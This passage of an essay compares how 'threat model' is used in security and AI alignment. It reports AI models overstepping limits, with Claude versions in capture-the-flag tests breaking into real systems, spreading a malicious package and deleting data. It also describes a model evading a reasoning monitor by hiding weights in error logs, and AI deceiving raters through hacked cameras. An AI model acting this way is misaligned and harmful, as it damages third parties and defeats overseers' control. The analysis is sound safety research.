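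Ngo thought the identity and size of an attacker mattered more to governments than whether it was human. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download looks reckless if the worry is terrorists making biological weapons, but if the worry is a hostile state that will have such models anyway, free release might help everyone else defend themselves. Misaligned AI on a single rented server is also a different problem from misaligned AI throughout a major country's armed forces. Ngo proposed thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Defenders usually wouldn't need to know who was in charge of one.

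This suits an attacker specification well, because a bank that wants to stop anyone with certain powers from emptying its accounts doesn't need to know whether the thief is a person. But how the attack starts still matters to a developer. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little good if nobody has to make a request, and checking users' identities doesn't help either. A developer can also try to change what its own model is disposed to do, which it can't do with a terrorist. Ngo's coalitions seek power, so they exclude a model that causes damage through carelessness.

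### Filling in the form for a model

Shah and colleagues borrow an idea from computer security for misalignment: treat the AI system as an insider whom the company doesn't trust. An engineer who took this literally would try to write an attacker specification for the model, and would find some parts much easier to fill in than others. Compare a human thief:

| Part | A thief who wants a model's weights | The model itself |
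|---|---|---|
| Goal | To copy the weights | Unknown, and perhaps harmless |
| Knowledge | Public information and whatever insiders reveal | What it learned in training, and what it can work out about its situation |
| Powers | An outsider's, until a break-in succeeds | The tools, accounts and network access that people give it, and any more it can obtain |
| Resources | Money, staff and time | As many copies and as much running time as the developer allows |

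The developer controls most of the last two rows, so it can write down a lot there, but it can't just look up the model's skill. OpenAI treats any single measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later enable the model to do more. The model's knowledge is even harder to determine, since a developer may have a complete record of the training data without knowing what the model has concluded about how people watch it. Google has set a capability level for this combination of awareness and stealth, at which it could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control.

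The goal is the most difficult part, but cryptographers don't need to know an attacker's real goal. In the IND-CPA game, every attacker's goal is assumed to be guessing a coin flip. AI developers can also assume a goal. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". A claim that a system couldn't succeed even if directed toward sabotage would hold whatever the system's actual goal was.

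Such claims get harder to support as models improve. People give a useful model access to valuable things, and a capable model with that access could do some damage if it tried. OpenAI's list of possible claims about a misaligned model therefore includes claims about its disposition as well as its powers. A claim about powers might be that the model has no access to the channels it would need to cause harm. A claim about disposition might be that it consistently applies human values in unfamiliar situations. Claims about disposition have no counterpart in the encryption game, where nobody asks whether the attacker is well disposed.

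Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, thinks that a developer who needs to outwit its own system has already made a mistake. His non-adversarial principle is that nobody should run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. On this view, confining an AI system while it searches for a way out is like building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. A developer worried about what a system might do on the internet should first try to build one that would do no harm there. Disconnecting it can still be a sensible backup.

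The principle gives developers a goal but no way to recognize a system that is searching for ways to cause harm. A search can also behave like an attacker without being malicious. Suppose a software company lets an AI system choose among plans for reducing bug reports, and one plan in a million is to break the form that customers use to report bugs. A person choosing a plan at random would almost never pick that one. A search through ten million random plans has a 99.995% chance of finding it at least once, and the system will then choose it because it brings the number of reports to zero. A measure that is right almost every time may be good enough against random noise, but its rare failures can decide the outcome of a search, much as Eve's deliberate changes defeat Alice's checksum.

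Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to applying security thinking to the part of alignment concerned with training models to have good values. He argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop hardly any, because attackers switch to the ones that work. The training process isn't an opponent and won't adapt to defeat a training method, so one that gives a model good values 99% of the time should keep doing so. A critic on LessWrong agreed that training is neutral but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, so anyone designing the training still has to think about what the search will find.

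They disagree less than this suggests. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be "thinking back", and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. They dispute whether the analogy also applies earlier, while training is still shaping the model. Recent evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Its researchers found cases of biased reasoning during training but saw no increase as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding the bias. But they also report that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, becomes harder to reduce as models advance, as one would expect if training works like a search.

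### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. All four occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They also said that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

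The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company had a similar name to the fictional target and the model could reach it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
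- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized its error. When researchers reran the test from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

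Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. At that stage it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards readings of the evidence that let them continue, and reckless about possible harm. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

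The incidents are hard to place in the DeepMind scheme. They weren't misuse, because the testers asked only for an attack on a fictional target. They looked like mistakes in the July account, but they are misalignment according to the September one. Shah and colleagues' broad definition of "knowingly" probably covers Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The case of Opus 4.7 is less clear, since it correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about having permission.

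Cotra's story wouldn't have predicted them either. Alex hides its intentions and eventually seizes power for its own ends, whereas Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. The older argument about utility maximizers, that extra resources help with almost any goal, comes closer. In pursuit of the exercise, Mythos 5 at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.

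The companies' lists of severe risks would have left out these particular events because the damage was too small. Anthropic had already reported milder cases of both biased reasoning and recklessness, so its list included this general kind of failure. But it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no solution within the permitted scope, and it didn't anticipate the incidents in its pre-release tests.

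An ordinary engineering review of the test set-up would have had a better chance of catching the problem. Its diagram would have shown a trust boundary between the exercise and the internet, and somebody would have had to ask what happens if that boundary is open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a network review wouldn't have revealed the models' biased reasoning, and the next failure might not depend on a network error.

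An attacker specification would have covered all four cases if it had assumed that the model would attack anything it could reach. Anthropic found no sign of such hostility in the models, but assuming it leads to the right precautions without anyone having to guess how a model might justify continuing to itself. Yudkowsky's principle is less useful in practice here, because testing hacking ability requires asking the model to search for a way in.

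The incidents also show that a system can defeat a safeguard without intending to. Anthropic later tested a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise to its tests. In a replication, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time it was, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

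### Official wording

Regulators also have to choose a term. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code identifies the "systemic risks" from its model, then analyses each one. The analysis includes testing the model, "modelling the systemic risk" and estimating the risk.

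"Risk" is a more natural word than "threat" for a danger that may involve no attacker. The American standards agency NIST defines threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a particular thing, such as an application or a piece of data. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A power-grid system that overloads a line by mistake could be a risk, but it has no obvious place in either the definition or the taxonomy.

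Companies that have to satisfy regulators mix the two vocabularies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law, uses "systemic risk modelling" and "threat modeling" on the same page, and "risk scenarios and threat models" two pages earlier. OpenAI says its tests cover "the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling", which is exactly the wording Google uses.

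The two OpenAI documents also differ in how severe a harm must be for them to cover it. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the gang's attack on the hospitals led to 200 deaths and a few billion dollars of damage, it would be severe enough for the first document but not the second.

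## What is lost or confused when the term changes fields

Suppose an AI company fears that one of its models might copy its own weights to an outside computer. As a safeguard, the company uses a monitor, a second AI system that reads the model's written reasoning and stops the model if it seems to be planning to do this. The company then writes in a report, "Our safeguard is robust under our threat model."

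A security engineer would expect the threat model to be an attacker specification, perhaps this one:

> The model's goal is to get its weights out of our network. It has information that a monitor reads its reasoning. It can run programs and write error logs, which an outside firm collects. It gets 1,000 attempts.

An alignment researcher could just as easily mean a failure story:

> The model learns that we are about to replace it. It works out a plan in its written reasoning, copies its weights to a rented server and carries on running there.

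Now a tester finds that the model can hide its weights in small pieces in the error logs while its reasoning looks innocent. If by "threat model" the company meant the attacker specification, its claim is false, because the model used only the powers on the list. If it meant the story, the claim still holds, because in the story the model writes its plan down and the monitor would catch that.

### Every attacker, or one course of events

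The two senses differ in more than subject:

| | Attacker specification | Failure story |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An attacker's goals, knowledge, powers and resources | A sequence of events that ends in harm |
| Logical form | "For every attacker in this class, the attack fails" | "There is a possible course of events that ends in harm" |
| What it excludes | Attackers with other goals or greater powers | Nothing explicitly; it just doesn't mention other sequences |
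| What would refute it | One successful attack within the limits | A good reason why one of the steps could not happen |
| What it is for | Testing a claim of security | Showing that a danger is credible, and choosing research |

The specification only defines the class of attackers. "For every" is part of a separate claim about that class. An attack can't refute a specification, though the specification can be unrealistic.

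Stopping one failure story achieves less than it seems to because of this difference in logical form. A failure story is a claim that at least one possible course of events ends in harm. To refute it, the company would have to show that no possible course of events does, which is a "for every" claim far too broad to prove. Catching the written plan rules out one sequence, but the trick with the error logs is another and remains possible.

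Shah wanted stories as a guide to research, which doesn't require a complete list of what could go wrong.

### Does the change of meaning lose anything?

Someone who thinks it does could argue like this:

1. People can test a safety claim only relative to stated conditions.
2. An attacker specification states them.
3. A single failure story does not.
4. So if a researcher writes "this method addresses threat model T", and T is a story, readers can't tell what the method has ruled out.
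5. Readers from security may assume that the question is settled.

The need for stated conditions has strong support from people who test defences for a living. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Take the claim that an image classifier is "robust". Anyone can repaint a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, which refutes the claim without teaching anybody anything. If the developers answer that repainting doesn't count, and then say the same about every later attack, nothing will ever refute it. (As worded, the premise is a little too strong, since the repainted cat does test the unlimited claim. It just isn't a useful test.)

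Attacker specifications vary in how well they state the conditions of an attack. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) gives a typical one for chatbots. The attacker can use a chat window, such as a bank's support bot, but can't see inside the model, and wants, among other things, to corrupt the bot's answers and put it out of service. This is already useful to a tester, but a specification of this kind also needs a limit on attempts, because someone with a chat window could send anywhere from one message to a million.

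In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that anyone who thinks of a threat should be able to find out whether it is in scope by reading a short section of the system's documentation. They admit that nobody will fully meet this standard overnight. They have seen AI researchers put more effort into stating what their systems guarantee than into "negative guarantees", their term for precise statements of what a system does not protect against.

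A single story about AI risk plainly falls short of a threat model in the security sense, but few people mean only the single story. Cotra expected hers to stand for many others, and *Threat Model Literature Review* sorted its ten accounts into groups. A group has a boundary, so a researcher can at least ask whether a new case falls inside it.

A story doesn't determine which group of models it represents. The escaping model could represent models that write down a plan to copy their weights, models that try to copy their weights by any means, or models that resist replacement. The monitor might do very well against the first group and badly against the others. A company that picks the group after seeing its test results can always find one that its safeguard handles. If the company fixes the group in advance, it has to state what the model knows, what it can access and how many attempts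 it gets, which is most of an attacker specification. The reply therefore works only if the company does this extra writing.

"Addresses" is also a weak verb. A method that halved the chance of an escape would do well by Shah's measure, even if it didn't rule anything out. The measure is still a sensible way to choose between projects.

The premise about readers is the weakest, because it needs evidence of what readers assume, and no study appears to have measured how often people misunderstand "threat model". A small experiment could measure this by showing the company's sentence to fifty security engineers and fifty alignment researchers and asking which of ten events would prove the sentence false.

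Without that evidence, one can reasonably reply that context usually makes the meaning clear. Readers can tell the story about Alex and Magma from a security guarantee or a limit on pixel changes. Context helps least in documents with readers from several fields, such as company safety policies. OpenAI's policy uses "threat model" in both senses a page apart.

### Five confusions

Studies of related terms, and of the tests that threat models are supposed to guide, suggest several separate mistakes a reader could make.

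Most obviously, the borrowed term can suggest a precision that its new use lacks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns that developers who use established safety and security terms without the rigour behind them can give people a false sense of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further, accusing AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones.

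A safety case, for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. Other people decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case shows that the system meets their standard. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set the target, which critics say gets the order backwards.

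Their main examples are "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so their criticism applies to "threat model" only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because "threat model" never had one exact meaning in security to lose, as Shostack's 2008 list of its senses shows. But an AI developer who uses the phrase can still benefit from the prestige of work like the encryption game, where it has an exact meaning. Their evidence is also limited to the wording of published documents, which can show that a definition has changed but not that anyone has misread it.

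The problem of unstated scope is better documented. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming covers and often only a vague purpose. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Organizers hoped that a broad brief would produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Readers who know only that testers looked for harmful behaviour can't tell which kinds of harm the testers never tried.

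Feffer and colleagues define a threat model as the risk or risks for which people are evaluating a model, and put the testers' time, computing power and access under other headings. On this definition, "hate speech" could be a complete threat model, though it doesn't specify whether the attacker can only type prompts or can tamper with the training data. The papers they surveyed differed on this point, with many assuming the first kind of attacker and others the second. In 69 of the 104 papers, the only harms were ones that people define differently, such as hate speech, so readers may also disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

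Feffer and colleagues also give a reason not to standardise the vocabulary too soon. Red-teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", and in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Vagueness does less harm when people are looking for faults than when they are assuring a regulator that few remain. Feffer and colleagues use "security theater" only for treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk. They had only public accounts, and companies may be more careful in private.

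Missing limits also produce results that nobody can compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One method changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, and it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. The other adds a string of odd characters to the request, and it succeeded on 31%. But the method that changes settings collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the method that adds characters got a single response after 500 rounds of refining its string. If a request has just a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is:

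> 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The researchers then tried a smaller version of Llama 2 with no jailbreak at all. They sent each harmful request 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88%, though success was judged differently. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may just come from trying many times.

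A stated limit on attempts would have made the unequal comparison obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful requests the test should represent, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. A clear definition of success matters in practice. For example, one published set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

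Not all of these problems come from wording. Suppose two systems each give in to half of all attacks, and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time about both. If the judge mostly raises false alarms about one system and mostly misses successful attacks on the other, it can report attack success rates of 60% and 46%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also blame small datasets and unreliable test set-ups, which a better definition of "threat model" would not fix.

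The word "threat" can also lead people to look for an attacker who isn't there. *Evolution of My AI Safety Threat Models* (2026) describes a lecture slide that groups the dangers into three clusters: a highly capable misaligned agent, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing their influence over society), and misuse. Misuse involves an attacker, and a misaligned agent is arguably one, but gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

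An engineer who wrongly assumes an attacker might throw away a useful safeguard, because a defence that fails against attackers, such as Alice's checksum, can still work against accidents. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, think some critics of language models come close to doing this. Training on human feedback and filtering a model's inputs and outputs both reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks get past them.

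Overlooking a real attacker is usually more dangerous than assuming one who doesn't exist. According to Carlini and colleagues, if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. That may be safe enough for an ordinary user, but someone deliberately searching for the fault may find it in an afternoon.

Finally, what is being protected can change without anyone saying so. In Khlaaf's account, safety engineers keep a system from harming the world, while security engineers protect the system from outside threats. Khlaaf therefore thinks threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system does to people.

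Qi and colleagues use the same distinction to explain a dispute over jailbreak demonstrations. Researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Critics, who are judging the danger to the public, object that the instructions are too naive and impractical to increase it. A security researcher, who is judging whether the guardrail held, can answer that an attacker made the system comply when the developer meant it to refuse.

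The company with the monitor might likewise be protecting its model's weights as valuable property, or protecting the public from what could happen if they get out. The monitor could serve both purposes. But a company can keep its weights perfectly secure and still sell a model that gives people fatal medical advice.

Threat modelling as many engineers practise it doesn't fit neatly into Khlaaf's division. The dentist's engineers were protecting patients as well as a database, and an AI company that studies misuse is protecting the public from its own customers. One kind of failure also often leads to the other. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker can compromise a system, which then harms the people around it.

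### When nobody is attacking

One response to these confusions would be to insist that "threat model" always means an attacker specification. That would lose something as well.

Suppose a hospital reviews its AI systems with a form that has a box for the attacker. Staff can enter a ransomware gang, but they would have to leave the box blank for a system that misreads doses because the hospital redesigned its prescriptions, or for pharmacists who gradually stop checking the system because it is nearly always right. A danger with a blank box is easy to drop from the list. Dangers with social causes are the easiest to drop because, as in Critch's story of competing companies that use up the water and oxygen, there is no single culprit to name.

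In security, a threat doesn't have to involve an attacker. The 1999 Microsoft memo and NIST's glossary entry for *threat event* both allow for accidental threats. Khlaaf would instead start from hazards, meaning conditions that can result in a system causing harm, and treat a threat as one kind of hazard. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in 1,000 and one in 10. This harm can happen even when everyone uses the model as intended.

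Khlaaf sets the conditions by borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the circumstances in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI, the description would include the application, the people involved and the parts of the system through which harm could arise.

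A safety claim needs stated conditions to be testable, and an attacker specification is one way of stating them. A hospital could instead claim that its system reads every dose correctly from three named forms, in English, if the scan is legible. One wrong reading under those conditions would refute the claim, even with no attacker involved. Such cases weaken any argument that only attacker specifications make safety claims testable.

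Khlaaf's method suits a system with one job better than a general-purpose model with thousands. Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The method would also be hard to apply to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the relevant conditions would then include what the model has inferred about its situation, and developers can't yet specify that with much confidence.

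### Another word, or more words

Security already has a good name for a story. NIST defines a *threat scenario* as a set of separate threat events, linked to one or more sources and partially ordered in time. Cotra's story fits this definition well. Its events are only partially ordered, since it makes little difference whether the copies of Alex take over science or business first. Another candidate is "risk scenario", which the security practitioner Jacob Kaplan-Moss uses in *Writing a risk scenario* (2025) for a fictional but plausible event that could harm an organization.

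Alignment researchers also have a separate label, LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, for narratives about possible catastrophes. The category includes Critch's story, which DeepMind's reviewers counted as a threat model. The label has existed since at least 2024 without displacing the older usage, so a better word is unlikely to replace "threat model" just by being available. The EU's "systemic risk" avoids suggesting an attacker, but it is no more specific about scope than "threat model" is.

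A qualified phrase is easier to adopt. Qi and colleagues write of "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" threat models, so readers know whether to expect an attacker. Some cases are hard to classify this way, such as the people Qi and colleagues mention who type hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun. A model that hides its mistakes to win approval is at least as hard to classify. The qualifier also doesn't specify the attacker's powers or the number of attempts.

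*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a standard taxonomy for the whole field and ranks it ninth for cost-effectiveness. It says that different communities interpret "AI security", "alignment", "trustworthiness" and "control" differently. A shared glossary would help people writing new documents, but it could not settle the scope of any particular claim.

The most useful remedy is the one that Hall and colleagues suggest, which is to keep the word if you like and write out the scope, including what it leaves out. Suppose the company closes the gap in its error logs and tests the monitor again. It could then replace its sentence with this:

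> In 1,000 attempts, the model did not get its weights out of our network. It had information about the monitor, and it could run programs and write error logs. We did not test what it could do with an employee's help.

This wording is longer and sounds less impressive than "robust under our threat model". It is also a weaker claim, since a thousand failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail. But a security engineer and an alignment researcher would understand it the same way, and both could see that the tests didn't cover an escape with an employee's help.

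## Using a failure story to refute a safety claim

A single failure story can be enough to refute a safety claim. If a researcher claims that a training method works in every plausible situation, one plausible situation in which it fails proves the claim wrong. Christiano based a research method on this reasoning, which he described in *My research methodology* (2021). Blocking one failure story does little to show that a system is safe, however, because other stories remain.

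Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted a training algorithm that would work however those facts turned out. The algorithm also had to be competitive, because otherwise a company could do better with an unsafe method.

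### The procedure

The work happens on paper, in a loop:

1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which it can't compete.
3. Add detail to the story, and see whether the details contradict each other or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the algorithm to deal with it, or write down an assumption that rules it out.
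5. Start again with the new algorithm or the new assumption.

One of Christiano's assumptions is "strategy stealing", roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence. This narrows the safety claim, much as Rescorla and Korver narrowed theirs by trusting the machines at both ends of a connection. If every algorithm fails, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment may be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

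His simplest example is an AI that observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

Christiano's story against this algorithm goes as follows:

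- The prediction model comes to understand the world better than the people who rate its videos.
- Some plans would gain the AI influence in ways that are obvious to the model but that people can't see or understand.
- The AI could use that influence to hack the cameras, so that they show a convincing fiction.
- The fiction can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about.
- The search therefore picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to create the fiction.

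He then suggests details to test the story. The AI might set some configuration files so that they open a security hole nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its job was to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks used to judge the cluster. He also suggests specifying how the search works and how much of the budget goes to human ratings.

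Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The method doesn't require the failure to be likely. He found nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, so he concluded that human feedback couldn't handle the worst plausible case and looked for something better.

His next candidate, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. In the failure story, an AI might learn from an enormous amount of video to predict things that happen off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The learning process is too complex for the AI to repeat later and has too many intermediate results to store, so the assistants couldn't break it into pieces and check them. People would have to give up a valuable model or trust one that might be hiding hacked cameras.

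### A story with a mistake in it

Imitative generalization was meant to solve that problem. The training searches for a model that a person can understand, perhaps with AI help, and use to predict the videos, rather than accepting any model that predicts them. Someone who understood the model might be able to tell whether a plan involved hacking a camera.

In Christiano's story, the AI learns to model the world entirely in terms of atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and reads the video data directly from the simulation. Training favours simple models, and an explanation of which atoms make up a person or a camera would add length without improving the predictions, so the trained model doesn't include one. People end up with accurate facts about atoms but still can't tell whether the cameras show what is really happening.

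As Christiano filled in the details, he noticed that the AI couldn't simulate every atom in the world, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate its own atoms too. The AI has to model at least some of the world more roughly, at a higher level.

But the rougher concepts could still be more fine-grained than ours, or they could be alien and easier to compute with. Explaining how they relate to people and cameras would again add length without improving the predictions. Using atoms in the story was a mistake, but the failure didn't depend on them, and Christiano went back to revising or replacing the algorithm.

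### Compared with a counterexample

Christiano's goal can be written as one sentence with two parts:

> There is a training algorithm A such that, for every plausible situation s, A is competitive and does not produce an egregiously misaligned AI in s.

A failure story describes one situation, which refutes the safety claim for one algorithm but leaves open whether a better algorithm exists. A commenter on the post compared the method to a technique for writing programs automatically. One part of the system finds a program that works on a short list of inputs, and another looks for an input on which that program fails. The system adds that input to the list and searches for a program again. Neither part has to handle "there is a program" and "for every input" at the same time.

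People who design algorithms by hand use counterexamples in the same way. Suppose someone claims that you can always make up a sum with the fewest coins by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, this method makes 6 from three coins (4 + 1 + 1), but two are enough (3 + 3). This one case makes the claim false, however rarely anyone needs to pay exactly 6.

Christiano points out that theorists often start with something much vaguer, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. They describe roughly how an algorithm would fail and fix the problem without writing out the whole network. They could list every point and link if challenged, whereas nobody can list everything in a story about the world. He accepts that this makes a theorist's sense of a hard case better grounded, but thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

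It does make refutation by a story less final. The coin example will always be a counterexample, but a story that seems coherent may turn out to contain a contradiction, as the one about atoms did. Even a coherent story refutes only the claim that the method works in every plausible situation, and doesn't show that the method will fail in practice.

According to Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), readers often mistake a failure story for a prediction. One of its examples is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. A newcomer could easily conclude that researchers are confident that AI trained on rewards will do this, when they mean that the rewards can't rule it out. A safety plan that relied on AI systems wireheading would be about as bad as one that relied on them not wireheading.

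Failing to find a failure story does not by itself prove a safety claim, since the searcher may lack imagination or have stopped too soon. Christiano hoped at best for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to think of a plausible failure, followed by a lot of practical testing. He did not expect a proof of safety. Confidence in AES also rests on decades of failed attacks, but the attackers had an exactly specified cipher to work on and could tell whether an attack had succeeded.

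Another commenter objected that the method ultimately needs a conclusion about all plausible stories, which seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that this made little practical difference while failures were easy to find, and that once they became hard to find, researchers could instead try to explain why no failure story was possible.

### From a card game to a definition

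Christiano also saw a precedent in the early days of modern cryptography. He wrote that people then worked by telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret, and that these stories only gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security. Semantic security means, roughly, that an efficient attacker can't work out anything about a message from its ciphertext that they couldn't work out without it. The IND-CPA game is another way of stating this.

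The paper that introduced the idea, Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic encryption & how to play mental poker keeping secret all partial information* (1982), does have a story behind it. In mental poker, two people play cards over the telephone. Alice encrypts the cards, shuffles them and sends them to Bob, who picks a hand for each player without being able to read the cards. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali point out that the game would be invalid if an encrypted card revealed its suit or colour. They add that Richard Lipton had already found a leak of this kind in an existing version of the game, which revealed one bit about each card.

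Lecture slides from Purdue University (2005) explain the leak, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose the cards are numbered 2 to 10, and the players divide each result by 11 and keep only the remainder. Alice's secret key is 3, so she encrypts a card by cubing its number. The 5 becomes a 4, because 5 cubed is 125, which leaves a remainder of 4.

In this arithmetic, 5 is a square because 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 5 when divided by 11. The squares among the cards are 3, 4, 5 and 9. Encryption turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares, whichever key Alice uses, so Bob can tell which group a card is in even though he can't read it. Four of the five non-squares are higher than 5, but only one of the four squares is, so he deals himself the non-squares and gives Alice the squares.

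Using only squares as cards would fix this leak, but another might remain. Goldwasser and Micali instead asked for encryption that hides all partial information from any efficient attacker, whatever the messages are. Their own scheme uses the same property that had given Bob his advantage, encrypting a 0 as a random square and a 1 as a random non-square. The arithmetic now uses a large number whose factors only the recipient knows. The scheme meets their standard if nobody else can efficiently tell the squares from the non-squares, which cryptographers believe is the case.

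The scheme was simple but inefficient, because it encrypted each bit of the message as a number as long as the key. Joye and Libert, in *Efficient Cryptosystems From 2k-th Power Residue Symbols*, credit it with introducing semantic security but call it quite wasteful for large messages. The definition has proved more useful than the first scheme that met it, because others have since proposed more efficient schemes.

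This supports Christiano's account, except that the change wasn't very gradual. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, so the field got its definition within about six years.

This was possible partly because messages and ciphertexts are strings of bits, which a theorem can describe completely. Goldwasser and Micali could also treat every attacker as an efficient algorithm and base their proof on a well-studied problem. They didn't need to decide which leaks were harmful, because they could forbid all of them.

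Alignment researchers can't copy that last step. A ciphertext doesn't have to reveal anything to an eavesdropper, but an AI has to affect the world to be useful, so researchers can't simply forbid all effects. They have to distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. In the camera story, that means defining what counts as deceiving a person.

One commenter asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made him much more pessimistic, since it had done so for the commenter. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system before anyone builds it, and that the main problem is that people don't prioritize security. He also thought alignment was more about not creating an adversary. But he accepted that he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through cases where the analysis itself was subtly wrong. OAEP, whose faulty proof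 was accepted for seven years, looks like such a case.

### How plausible is plausible enough?

Shah liked the method but wondered how to tell when a story was good enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. He offered a story that would count against any algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that works in all the circumstances they considered, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises.

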